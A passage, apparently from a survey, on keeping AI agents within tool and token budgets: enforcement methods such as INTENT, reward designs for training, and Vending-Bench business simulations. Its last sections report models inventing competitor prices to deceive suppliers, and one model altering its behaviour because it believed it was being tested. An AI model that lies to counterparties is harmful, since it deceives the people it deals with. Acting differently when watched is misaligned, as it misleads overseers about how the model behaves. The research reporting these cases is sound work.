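Verification contributed more than planning on BrowseComp. Removing verification lowered the accuracy of the version that stops early from 18.7% to 15.4%, while removing planning lowered it to 17.0%. Planning contributed more on the Chinese questions, where accuracy was 39.1% with both, 37.7% without verification, and 34.6% without planning. BATS also looks most economical when it stops early. In a separate test on the Chinese questions, its first accepted answers were right more than 37% of the time at about 23 cents per question, while voting cost over 50 cents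 per question to match that accuracy.

A limit on tool calls controls little of this spending directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues price a search or page view at a tenth of a cent, so the roughly 100 calls in a BATS run cost about 10 cents, and nearly all of the other dollar goes on tokens. (Some of the same researchers have since proposed a related system. Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, divide the budget between deepening one attempt and running several in parallel, and they too report higher accuracy at a lower overall cost.)

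### Cut-offs, pruning and quotas

The crudest way to enforce a budget is to end the run when it reaches the limit. In the coding experiment by Nabi and colleagues, a limit that allowed about two attempts cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but it also lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. On another set of short programs, the agent solved 63.0% with a budget for one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. A smaller model solved 11.1% of its tasks without a limit and none under any of the limits.

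Token limits are hard to enforce exactly because a request's total token use isn't known until the model has replied. The harness in *GateTruth* (2026), a test of agents that write hardware designs, checks the budget only between calls, so it can overshoot, as Avilla's dollar cap can. Nabi and colleagues' harness estimates the size of the next request, sets aside 512 tokens for the reply, and blocks the request if the total would exceed the limit. Under the tightest limit they first planned, this rule would have kept 24 of 164 tasks from starting, so they had to raise the limit.

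A tool with a fixed price is easier to budget for, because the harness can compare the price with the remaining budget before the call. Liu, Tian and colleagues added this check to a search method from *ToolLLM* (2023), in which the agent follows one line of action and can back up to try another if it fails. If the next call costs more than the remaining budget, the program drops that line of action and the agent has to try something else.

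Pruning guarantees that an agent stays within budget, but it comes too late to prevent a bad allocation. In the earlier example, the agent spent 38 of its 50 credits on Google's cash flow statement and then tried to buy a balance sheet for 23. Pruning would block the second purchase, but backtracking would not recover the 38 credits already spent.

Fixed quotas address this by dividing up the budget before the run starts. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Budget-Constrained Tool Learning with Planning*, estimate the value $v_i$ of each tool from records of past use. It is the share of earlier calls that a classifier judged helpful, with more weight on calls made for similar requests. The records also give a maximum number of uses $F_i$. A program then chooses the number of calls $f_i$ to each tool that solves

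$$\max \sum_i f_i v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i c_i \le B, \quad f_i \le F_i$$

where $c_i$ is the price and $B$ is the budget. This is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.

Suppose the budget is 20, with these invented tools.

| Tool | Price | Value per call | Maximum calls | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
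| B | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

Two calls to A and one to C cost exactly 20 and have a total value of 1.5, more than any other combination within the budget. One call to each tool would have a total value of 1.4. The harness therefore removes B before the run, then removes A after two calls and C after one. If the agent calls a removed tool, it receives an error message.

The example also shows the method's weakness. Adding up values counts a second call to A as worth as much as the first, even if it returns the same information. If the answer depends on a fact that only B can supply, the plan has ruled out calling B before the agent has read anything.

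Quotas still worked well in the original experiment. Zheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 1,100 requests with a budget of 20 and random tool prices from 1 to 10. With the backtracking search alone, the agent solved 28.8% of requests within budget at an average cost of 78.3. With quotas, it solved 64.5% at an average cost of 9.2. The agent without quotas solved 63.8% if over-budget solutions are counted, so quotas cut spending by nearly 90% with no measurable loss in requests solved. With the prices and remaining budget in the prompt but no quotas, the agent solved 29.0% within budget.

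### INTENT and the rest of the plan

Quotas don't change with what the agent learns during the run. Liu, Tian and colleagues' own system, INTENT, checks whether the budget would cover both the call the agent is proposing and what it is likely to do next.

The simpler variant, the Monte Carlo Oracle, simulates one possible continuation of the run. A small language model, trained on records of real tool calls, generates a simulated reply to the proposed call. The agent's own model then chooses its next step as if the reply were real, and this continues until it reaches a simulated answer. If the total price of all the calls in the simulation is within the remaining budget, the harness makes the proposed call for real; otherwise it rejects it. The result depends heavily on luck, because one simulation may include an unusually helpful reply or a long series of failures.

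INTENT reduces this element of luck by simulating a future in which every call gives the agent what it wanted. The simulation shows the agent's plan, and a separate predictor estimates the chance $\rho_k$ that each call $k$ would really succeed. If the agent repeated a call until it worked, with the same chance each time, it would need $1/\rho_k$ attempts on average. INTENT therefore divides each price by the chance of success and allows the proposed call if it is affordable now and

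$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le B_t$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget and $\gamma$ is a risk factor. Suppose the plan has a call that costs 10 with a 0.5 chance of success and one that costs 20 with a 0.8 chance. Their expected costs are 20 and 25, for a total of 45. With $\gamma = 1$, the plan fits a budget of 50 but not one of 40, although the list prices add up to only 30.

The experiments used $\gamma = 0.5$, which makes the rule much more permissive. The same plan counts as 22.5 credits, so INTENT would allow the first call with only 25 credits left, even though the two calls cost 30 at list price. The sum is deliberately pessimistic, because an agent may learn from a failed call or switch tools instead of repeating it. Higher values of $\gamma$ reduced both spending and success. At 0.5, only the check that the agent can afford the next call guarantees that it stays within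 budget.

After a rejection, the agent receives a message that its plan will probably exceed the budget. The message gives the remaining budget and lists the expected calls, each with its price, chance of success and expected cost. It includes a request to use fewer or different tools, or to answer with the information the agent already has. Liu, Tian and colleagues leave the simulated replies out of the message because the agent might mistake them for real information.

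The agent can also override a rejection by immediately proposing the same call again. INTENT treats the repeat as a sign that the call is necessary and allows it if the remaining budget covers it. The planner's strictest intervention is to remove a tool for the rest of the task when the tool's predicted chance of success is below 10%.

Liu, Tian and colleagues also ran the request for Google's accounts through INTENT. The agent again proposed buying the cash flow tool for 38 credits, then an income statement for 11. Together they would have fitted the budget at list price, but the predictor gave the cash flow tool only a 35% chance of success, which brought the expected cost to about 121 credits, or 60 after applying the risk factor. INTENT rejected the call. It also rejected the agent's next proposal, a 7-credit tool with a 2% chance of success, but allowed the third, which cost 9 credits.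 The agent then bought the income statement and the balance sheet, and finished at 43 credits.

The INTENT paper presents this example as a success, but part of the agent's answer is wrong. The user wanted Google's current ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. The agent estimated current liabilities by subtracting shareholders' equity from total liabilities. That calculation doesn't give current liabilities, so the resulting ratio of 0.73 is meaningless. INTENT improved the agent's purchases but did not check how the agent used the data it bought.

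### How the methods compare

Liu, Tian and colleagues compared all these methods on the 765 StableToolBench tasks described earlier, with a budget of 50 credits. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved within budget, and token use is relative to that of an agent without cost information.

| Method | Pass rate, GPT-4.1 mini | Average cost | Token use | Pass rate, GPT-5 nano | Average cost | Token use |
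|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices stated, no enforcement | 30.9% | 43.4 | 0.56× | 48.5% | 38.1 | 0.76× |
| Pruning | 44.9% | 35.2 | 1.14× | 57.2% | 35.6 | 1.08× |
| Quotas | 46.4% | 32.5 | 0.84× | 57.7% | 36.2 | 0.87× |
| BATS | 53.0% | 35.6 | 4.13× | 52.8% | 32.6 | 5.76× |
| Monte Carlo Oracle | 58.9% | 27.1 | 2.15× | 71.4% | 31.9 | 2.28× |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 24.9 | 1.70× | 76.0% | 29.2 | 2.40× |

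Every method with enforcement stayed within budget on every task. INTENT had the highest pass rate and the lowest average cost with both models. With GPT-5 nano, it solved 92.6% as many tasks as the exhaustive search found solvable.

The predictions and simulations explain only part of this lead. Liu, Tian and colleagues removed parts of INTENT in turn, using GPT-4.1 mini. The pass rate was 60.2% when INTENT evaluated only the next call, without simulating later ones, and 59.3% when it assumed that every call would succeed, which at $\gamma = 0.5$ means comparing half the plan's list price with the budget. Both versions were still about 15 points ahead of pruning. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

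So something simpler probably explains most of the gap. The rejection message may help by giving the agent a reason to reconsider, though removing the list of expected calls from it lowered performance by only about one point. The backtracking search may also matter, since pruning and quotas both used it and INTENT did not. It would help to compare these systems with an ordinary agent that has a price list and a plain block on calls it can't afford, but the table doesn't include one.

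The BATS result needs particular caution because it comes from the paper on INTENT, a competing system. The version of BATS tested there followed the original procedure and prompts, but it had to use one shared budget instead of separate limits for each tool, and the number of verification rounds was capped. BATS was also designed for questions with many clues to check, while these tasks are requests to online services. INTENT also had the advantage of models trained on records from the same collection of services. Its lead over BATS is good evidence for this kind of task, but it doesn't show which system would do better on BrowseComp.

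### Changed prices and budgets

Liu, Tian and colleagues also varied the prices of the tools that the benchmark lists as useful for each task, between 50% below and 50% above their original level. INTENT's pass rate changed much less than that of the agent that was told the prices but had no enforced budget. INTENT solved more tasks as the budget grew, and on tight budgets it did about as well as the other agent did on much larger ones.

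The comparison here favors INTENT because a run that overspends counts as a failure. When prices rise, the unenforced agent fails any run in which it buys the same tools as before and goes over the limit. Comparing INTENT with pruning or quotas under the same changes would have shown whether looking ahead helps an agent adapt or whether blocking is enough.

INTENT's models were trained on fewer records, down to a thirty-second of the full set, to imitate a market with new tools. A few thousand records were enough for strong results. However, training on fewer records overall is an easier test than adding a tool with no records, for which INTENT's estimate of success is least reliable.

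The random prices were also unrelated to tool quality, so an agent that avoided expensive tools lost no quality on average. Where better data costs more, as in Liu, Tian and colleagues' own example of a financial analyst, avoiding expensive tools could make the answers worse.

### The cost of planning

The budget in these tests covers only tool fees, not the tokens used for planning. INTENT uses about three times as many tokens as an agent that has the prices in its prompt, and BATS uses more than seven times as many. With GPT-5 nano, INTENT also took about twice as long per task, on average, as an agent without cost information, and BATS took ten times as long.

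Whether INTENT saves money depends on how expensive the tools are relative to tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, it saves 10.3 credits per task in tool fees compared with pruning, but uses extra tokens equal to 56% of those used by an agent without cost information. INTENT is therefore cheaper overall than pruning if that agent's tokens cost less than about 18 credits per task. With GPT-5 nano, the break-even point is about 5 credits. The true thresholds are higher because some of the extra tokens come from the small predictive models and cost less than the agent's own. INTENT also solves more tasks, which may justify paying more.

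For web search at a tenth of a cent per call, though, this kind of planning would cost more than it saves. The default agent on BrowseComp spends about 8 cents per question on tokens and 1.6 cents on tools, so even eliminating all the tool fees wouldn't cover a 70% increase in tokens. Planning makes most sense for tools like the premium data service, where one bad purchase can use up most of a budget.

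### Compliance without economizing

Since the harness guarantees compliance, the perfect compliance in these tests is no evidence that the agents economized. A lower average price per call doesn't prove it either, because a block stops expensive calls more often than cheap ones, so the average would fall even if the agent's preferences stayed the same. With GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 24.2 credits without enforcement to 20.2 with pruning and 19.1 with INTENT. The distinction between enforcement and economizing matters because agents left to choose for themselves respond poorly to budgets. Wu, Gong and colleagues found that a larger budget either hardly changed which tools an agent bought or led it to buy research it didn't need, and Lin and colleagues found that strong agents don't necessarily have strong budget awareness.

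Liu, Tian and colleagues don't report how often INTENT rejected a call, so it is unclear how much of the low spending was due to the planner and how much to the agent's own restraint. If rejections were rare, the agent would be responsible for much of it. Their example, however, suggests that the agent showed little restraint. With INTENT in place, the agent first proposed the same 38-credit purchase that had ruined its run without enforcement. It had worked out that buying the income statement next would probably leave nothing for the balance sheet, but it proposed the purchase anyway.

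## Training agents to economize

INTENT stopped its agent from repeating a bad purchase by rejecting the call from outside, whereas training is meant to make the agent less likely to propose such a call. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores every attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the average of its group. An attempt that scores 1 in a group averaging 0.4 counts as 0.6 better than average. If all the attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from that group.

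Training that rewards only correct answers does not penalize extra tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that during such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per question. The trained models consistently exceeded the paper's estimate of the maximum number of calls they should need.

### Putting a price in the reward

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each call, so an attempt with $n$ calls scores $R - \lambda n$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a correct answer that takes twenty calls scores 0.

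A second method rewards a correct answer only if the attempt stays within a budget, using the all-or-nothing scoring rule of Liu, Tian and colleagues as a training reward. The reward does not penalize calls within the budget, so the agent has no incentive to make fewer than the budget allows.

A third method adjusts the charge to the task. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses the penalty

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ n-B)}{B}$$

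where $B$ is an allowance based on the number of calls in a reference solution and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Three calls too many cost $\alpha$ on a task with an allowance of three, but only a quarter of that on a task with an allowance of twelve. Calls within the allowance cost nothing, so the agent gains nothing by skipping one it needs.

A fixed penalty lacks this protection. Suppose an agent scores 10% on average when it answers a certain kind of question from memory. Four good searches would raise that to 60%, but at the start of training the agent searches badly and reaches only 25%.

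| Penalty per search | No searches | Four searches, early in training | Four searches, once skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.00 |

With a penalty of 0.15, searching never scores better than guessing. At 0.05, searching would score well above guessing once the agent was good at it, but it scores worse early in training. The agent therefore searches less and gets less practice. Once it stops searching, every attempt in a group makes zero calls, so none of the scores can reinforce searching. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of this danger when strong penalties start early in training. In this example, training without a penalty until the agent searches well would avoid the problem.

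### From overusing tools to avoiding them

Work on training agents to economize began in 2025. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) defined tool overuse as the share of all questions for which a model calls a tool even though it can answer without one. On school mathematics problems, this share was over 50% for Llama 3.1 8B. To reduce it, they used supervised fine-tuning, training models to reproduce worked examples in which each step included a reason why the model did or didn't need a tool. Tool use fell by 24%, and performance improved by more than 37%.

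Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that favors fewer tool calls. Small Qwen models trained this way made up to 73.1% fewer calls with comparable accuracy. Subtracting a penalty for each call could let a wrong answer with no calls outscore a correct answer with many, and multiplying prevents this.

Training with the OTC reward can still lead a model to avoid tools. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, rebuilt the OTC method and applied it to Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. At first, the reward removed wasteful calls from the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. An early version solved 52.1% of questions on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, with 5.6 calls each, compared with 51.3% and 10.7 calls before training. After 300 steps, however, the model made only 0.01 calls per attempt. The two smaller models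 didn't stop using tools in this way.

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the problem to OTC measuring each attempt against the correct attempt in its group that made the fewest tool calls. If one of eight attempts guesses the correct answer without searching, the standard for that question becomes zero calls. The standard gets stricter as the agent makes fewer calls.

CARE-PO fixes the standard before training. A separate model reads a successful run on each task, estimates how many calls the task needs ($B_{\text{ref}}$) and lists the evidence those calls should find. A correct answer then scores

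$$1+\tfrac12\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big),\qquad u=\frac{n}{B_{\text{ref}}}+(1-\text{Cov})$$

where Cov is the share of the evidence that the agent found and $\gamma$ sets the price of a call. Repeated calls count twice. With a reference budget of four calls and $\gamma = 1$, correct answers would score as follows.

| Calls | Evidence found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 1.23 |
| 4 | All | 1.00 |
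| 8 | All | 0.62 |
| 0 | None (a lucky guess) | 1.00 |

Finding the evidence quickly therefore earns more than guessing. A failed attempt gets some credit for the evidence it finds, but it always ranks below a successful one. Ye and colleagues also add the earlier successful run to each group, so that if all the agents in a group fail without searching, there is still a better run to compare them with.

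During training, the penalty per call is higher when the prompt contains a "low effort" tag and lower when it contains a "high effort" tag. These results are for the 9B model on GAIA.

| Agent | Questions solved | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| No extra training, budget stated in the prompt | 35.4% | 8.50 |
| OTC | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
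| CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |

Training more than halved the number of calls, whereas stating a budget did not reduce them. Over half of the reduction at low effort came from runs that would otherwise have used all 20 permitted calls, nearly all of which were failing anyway. But the agent also made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions it reliably answered both before and after training, so avoiding loops does not explain the whole reduction.

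The savings came with lower accuracy for the 9B model on all four sets of questions that mostly require only two facts. On one set, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. The 27B model had no significant loss. On such questions, an agent can cut few calls before it starts skipping necessary ones.

### A different budget for every attempt

An effort tag lets the user choose between two settings but does not set a limit. Lamb and colleagues used the budget meter described earlier to train Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to work within a numerical budget. They drew a new budget at random for each group of attempts.

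Most of the experiments used AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code that calls simulated apps for things like music and payments. The others used BabyAI, a grid of rooms and objects described in text. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of budget.

| Environment | Unit | What uses up one unit | Training budgets, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
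| AppWorld | Steps | A block of code, however many calls it makes | 10 to 29 |
| AppWorld | API calls | Any call to an app, including looking up its documentation | 10 to 29 |
| AppWorld | Tokens | Any token the model generates, including its reasoning | 896 to 3,904 |
| BabyAI | Turns | A reply, however many moves it contains | 5 to 34 |

For comparison, they trained an agent that saw the same budget messages but was rewarded only for task success. They set the AppWorld budgets at percentiles of that agent's spending, from the 1st, which it would nearly always have exceeded, to the 90th.

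If $C$ is what the agent spends without a cut-off, its natural compliance at budget $b$ is

$$\text{Comp}(b)=\Pr(C\le b)$$

and the share of tasks solved within budget, which they call budget utility, is

$$U(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\cdot\mathbb{I}(C\le b)\big]$$

Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-based rewards. In the table, $c$ is spending divided by the budget, $v$ is 1 if the agent overspent and 0 otherwise, $o$ is the overspending as a fraction of the budget, and $m$ is $o$ capped at 1. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The last column shows how far each reward fell behind the best one in tasks solved within budget, averaged over all budgets, units and model sizes.

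| Reward | Formula | Success, 20% over budget | Failure, at twice the budget | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | $R-\tfrac12 m-\Lambda v$ | 0.40 | −1.00 | 2.9 |
| Gate | $R(1-v)$ | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | $R-\min(1,\,c/2)$ | 0.40 | −1.00 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R+1-2\sigma(2o)$ | 0.80 | −0.76 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | $R-\sigma(2(c-1))$ | 0.40 | −0.88 | 4.3 |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2o}$ | 0.67 | 0 | 4.3 |
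| Gate-Neg | $R(1-v)-v$ | −1.00 | −1.00 | 6.0 |
| Rate | $R-\Lambda v$ | 0 | −1.00 | 7.5 |
| Trunc | $R$, with a cut-off at the budget | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | $R-\tfrac12 m$ | 0.90 | −0.50 | 14.0 |

$\Lambda$ is a price that rises during training when more than 5% of attempts at a budget overspend, and falls when fewer do. The scores above use its highest value, which is 0.5 for Dual and 1 for Rate. (Gate-Neg comes from the training of Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost from that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two recent Chinese models.)

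The order at the top of the table means little, because Lamb and colleagues trained most agents only once. When they repeated the training for Linear-Mag, the results differed by about ten points at some budgets. Linear-Mag's last place is more believable, because it stayed behind Sigmoid-Gate in the repeated runs except at the loosest budgets. Linear-Mag is also the mildest penalty. A success at twice the budget keeps half its reward, compared with at most about a quarter under any other fixed formula.

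Gate and Trunc reward the same outcome, success within budget, but Gate did better. Trunc ends training attempts at the limit, so the agent never learns from what happens after it. Gate lets an attempt that exceeds the budget continue but scores it zero. If another attempt in the group succeeds within budget, training makes the actions in the over-budget attempt less likely. So it may be better not to enforce the limit during training, even if the harness will enforce it later, although the longer attempts slow training.

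Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance but solved fewer tasks within budget than Gate. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finishing within budget and will overspend otherwise. Under Gate, continuing is worth 0.4 and giving up is worth 0, so the agent should continue. Under Gate-Neg, overspending scores −1, so continuing is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the agent should give up. A user who wants the limit respected even if fewer tasks get solved might prefer Gate-Neg, but when a cut-off already enforces the limit, giving up early only loses successes.

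Rate has a different weakness. If every attempt in a group overspends, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. GRPO then favors the attempts that solved the task, however much they spent. Dual avoids this by also penalizing attempts according to how much they overspend.

### How the trained agents saved

On AppWorld, agents trained with the stronger rewards kept to their budgets more often than the comparison agent and solved more tasks within them, whether the budget was in steps, tokens or API calls. The overall trend was the same on BabyAI. Lamb and colleagues plot these gains as curves but give no average. In some settings, some rewards did no better than training for task success. Without extra training, the 9B model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the 4B model solved 19%.

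The trained agents also met the stricter test of budget conditioning on AppWorld when budgets were set in steps or tokens, generally using more when they had more. The comparison agent used roughly the same amount whatever its budget. When budgets were set in API calls, the trained agents' usage depended mostly on task difficulty and changed little with the budget.

Batching several calls into one step probably explains part of this difference, because it reduces the number of steps but not the number of calls. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 API calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The comparison agent made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. These averages cover only runs that finished within budget. In one BabyAI run with a budget of seven turns,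 the agent planned to finish in five, put seven moves into a single turn and finished in four.

The response to token budgets is more surprising, because Ramp and Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from stating one. Training may explain the difference, but Lamb and colleagues' budgets are also easier to manage. They count only the tokens the model generates, so a long tool result can't use up the budget unexpectedly, and the prompt has the agent state how many tokens each step will take.

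No agent stayed within budget every time. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict limit still needs a cut-off.

### Training an agent to forecast

A trained agent can respond to a budget without being able to predict how much of it a task will use. Lin and colleagues trained this prediction skill separately, using Qwen2.5-7B and an easy version of Sokoban with one box and a 2,500-token budget. The model judged recorded runs and either estimated a range for the remaining tokens or answered "impossible".

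Before training, the model correctly judged whether the task was still feasible 25.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on 794 examples raised this to about 90%. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and needed only to learn the right answer format. Format must have mattered, since half the test cases were feasible and random guessing would have scored 50%. But the examples could also have taught the model to recognize when a task is no longer feasible, so the result doesn't establish that it already could.

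Ranges that were both correct and narrow were harder to learn. Fine-tuning raised the share of ranges that contained the true figure from 10.5% to between 26% and 53%, depending on how wide the ranges in the training examples were. After reinforcement learning, the share was 47% at best, with the middle of the range typically off by 28%. Training on examples with ranges of 1,000 tokens on either side raised the share above 90%, but such a range spans most of the budget.

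Reinforcement learning failed without supervised training first, and in most of these runs the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. Lin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by setting the reward at 0.2 for a correct "impossible" and up to 1.8 for a narrow range containing the true figure. But half the training cases were impossible, so always giving that answer earns an average reward of 0.10. An untrained model that always gives a range is right on about a tenth of the feasible cases, so it averages only about 0.05 if its correct ranges are half as wide as the true figure. Like the agent that stopped searching, the model settled on a safe behavior before it learned the skill that would have earned a higher reward.

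The 47% figure applies only to Sokoban. When models were trained and tested on the same kind of task, the ranges they gave contained the true figure 56.7% of the time in Search-R1 and 78.5% of the time in the warehouse task. On SWE-bench, the ranges never contained the true figure, and barely half the answers were in a valid format. Models tested on a different task from the one they trained on kept only 17% to 36% of their reward.

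### When prices change after training

Liu, Tian and colleagues object that prices and tool quality change after training. An agent that learned to avoid an expensive database may keep avoiding it after the price falls. The objection is strongest against a fixed penalty, because the price is built into the reward and the agent may never see it. Someone would have to retrain the agent to account for a new price.

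Price changes are less of a problem for agents trained with stated budgets. If every API call doubles in price, a user with the same money can afford half as many, so the harness can state a smaller budget. Lamb and colleagues trained the 9B model on budgets from 10 to 29 calls and tested it on budgets from 6 to 36, and the stronger rewards kept their advantage at the new values. When budgets were counted in steps, the advantage also carried over to apps the agents hadn't used in training and to ASTRA, a separate set of tasks with email, calendars and messages.

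The AppWorld experiments didn't test whether agents can adapt to changes in relative prices, because every API call uses one unit. Lamb and colleagues leave costs that change during a task to future work. The coding experiment in *Calibrate-Then-Act* did vary relative prices, but the trained agent responded to them only when it also had the odds. Including prices in training may not be enough if the agent can't judge what each action is likely to achieve.

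Changes in tool quality are even harder to handle than changes in price, because they don't appear in a price list. Lin and colleagues' forecasts transferred poorly, which suggests that what a model learns about costs is largely specific to the task. INTENT's predictor has the same weakness, but retraining a small predictor should take less compute than retraining the agent.

Lamb and colleagues' method could be extended to test the objection directly. Each training attempt would use new tool prices, stated in the prompt. The final test would reverse the usual order of prices or make one tool less reliable without telling the agent.

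## Agents that buy goods and services

In most experiments so far, researchers set the prices and the agent could only pay or not pay. An agent that buys goods can also bargain or look for another seller, so the price depends partly on its own skill. Its spending may also bring in money later. An agent running a shop may need weeks to sell the drinks it orders, so a falling balance doesn't necessarily mean that it is wasting money. BAGEN's simulated warehouse has the same delay. A shop also keeps whatever it doesn't spend, whereas an agent in EcoAgent-Bench gained nothing by finishing with half its budget left.

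These differences change the rule for when to spend. If a drink costs $c$ to buy and sells for $p$, and an unsold drink is worth nothing, the agent should order one more only if

$$q\,p > c$$

where $q$ is the chance of selling that extra drink in time. At a selling price of 2 dollars, a drink that costs 1.35 dollars is worth ordering if the chance is above 67.5%. If the agent bargains the cost down to 1 dollar, 50% is enough. So a better price justifies a larger order, and an agent that spends more may be the one that pays more attention to cost.

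### A simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. The run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

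Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so the agent should run it down as the year ends. The agent also can't just keep its 500 dollars, because the daily fee would use them up in 250 days.

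Andon Labs added better tools for notes and reminders to this version. According to Steel.dev's summary of the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops. These failures were not clearly related to how full the model's context was.

The table lists selected average final balances. Most come from Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an account of the November standings by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

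| Model | Final balance | Model fees for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | – |
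| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

Andon Labs usually runs each model only five or six times, so small differences between models mean little. For example, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, but Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7.

The model fees are the real money the provider would charge for the run. Andon Labs points out that GPT-6 Sol gets 93% of Astra's score for an eighth of the price. If the simulated dollars were real, Astra would still net $381 more, because it ends with $1,087 more and costs $706 more to run. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on Astra's own score.

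The agent may also have to pay for its own output inside the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the instructions give a price of 100 dollars per million output tokens. Andon Labs puts the average output of a run at 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost 6,000 to 10,000 dollars at that price. That looks too large for a business that starts with 500 dollars, so one of the figures may be wrong, or the charge may not come out of the balance. If the simulation did deduct that much, writing less would be one of the best ways for an agent to save money.

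### Paying too much

Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

GPT-5.1 did badly at dealing with suppliers, and Andon Labs blames this on too much trust in them. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent bought cans of soda for 2.40 dollars each and energy drinks for 6 dollars each. It also paid one supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. As a rough comparison, Opus 5.5 paid 1.35 dollars per soda early in one of its runs and was still trying to lower the price.

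Claude Fable 5.2 overpaid for nearly the opposite reason. 新智元 reports that it bargained weakly and placed only small orders, missing the wholesale discounts, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. If other agents buy a drink for $1 and sell it for $2, an agent that pays $1.40 and sells at the same price makes 40% less profit on each sale.

Each small order looks frugal, and small orders make sense with an unknown supplier because they limit the loss if the supplier keeps the money. But that protection is rarely worth a 40% premium. If the bulk price is 1 dollar per unit, paying 1.40 dollars for guaranteed delivery is cheaper on average only if more than about 29% of bulk orders never arrive. Small orders don't guarantee delivery, either. If each order is equally likely to go missing, splitting a large order into ten small ones leaves the expected loss the same and only makes the agent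 less likely to lose everything at once. That matters when the agent has 500 dollars, but much less once it has several thousand.

Fable 5.2 may have been cautious partly because it recognised the benchmark. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). It took a supplier's closure for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. The benchmark does include dishonest suppliers, so its suspicion was partly justified. Andon Labs attributes the agent's low score only partly to its reluctance to take risks. If an agent places small orders because it thinks it is being tested, its behaviour in the benchmark is a poor guide to how it would buy for a real shop.

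### Bargaining with false prices

Because prices are negotiable, an agent can also lower them by lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Soon afterwards, it told a competing supplier in writing that it was paying $1, a price it had requested from its own supplier but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price.

In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler whose price was $2.55 to match $2.45, then told another supplier that it was already getting $2.45. GPT-6 Sol also invented a competing quote. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so these cases shouldn't include memory errors.

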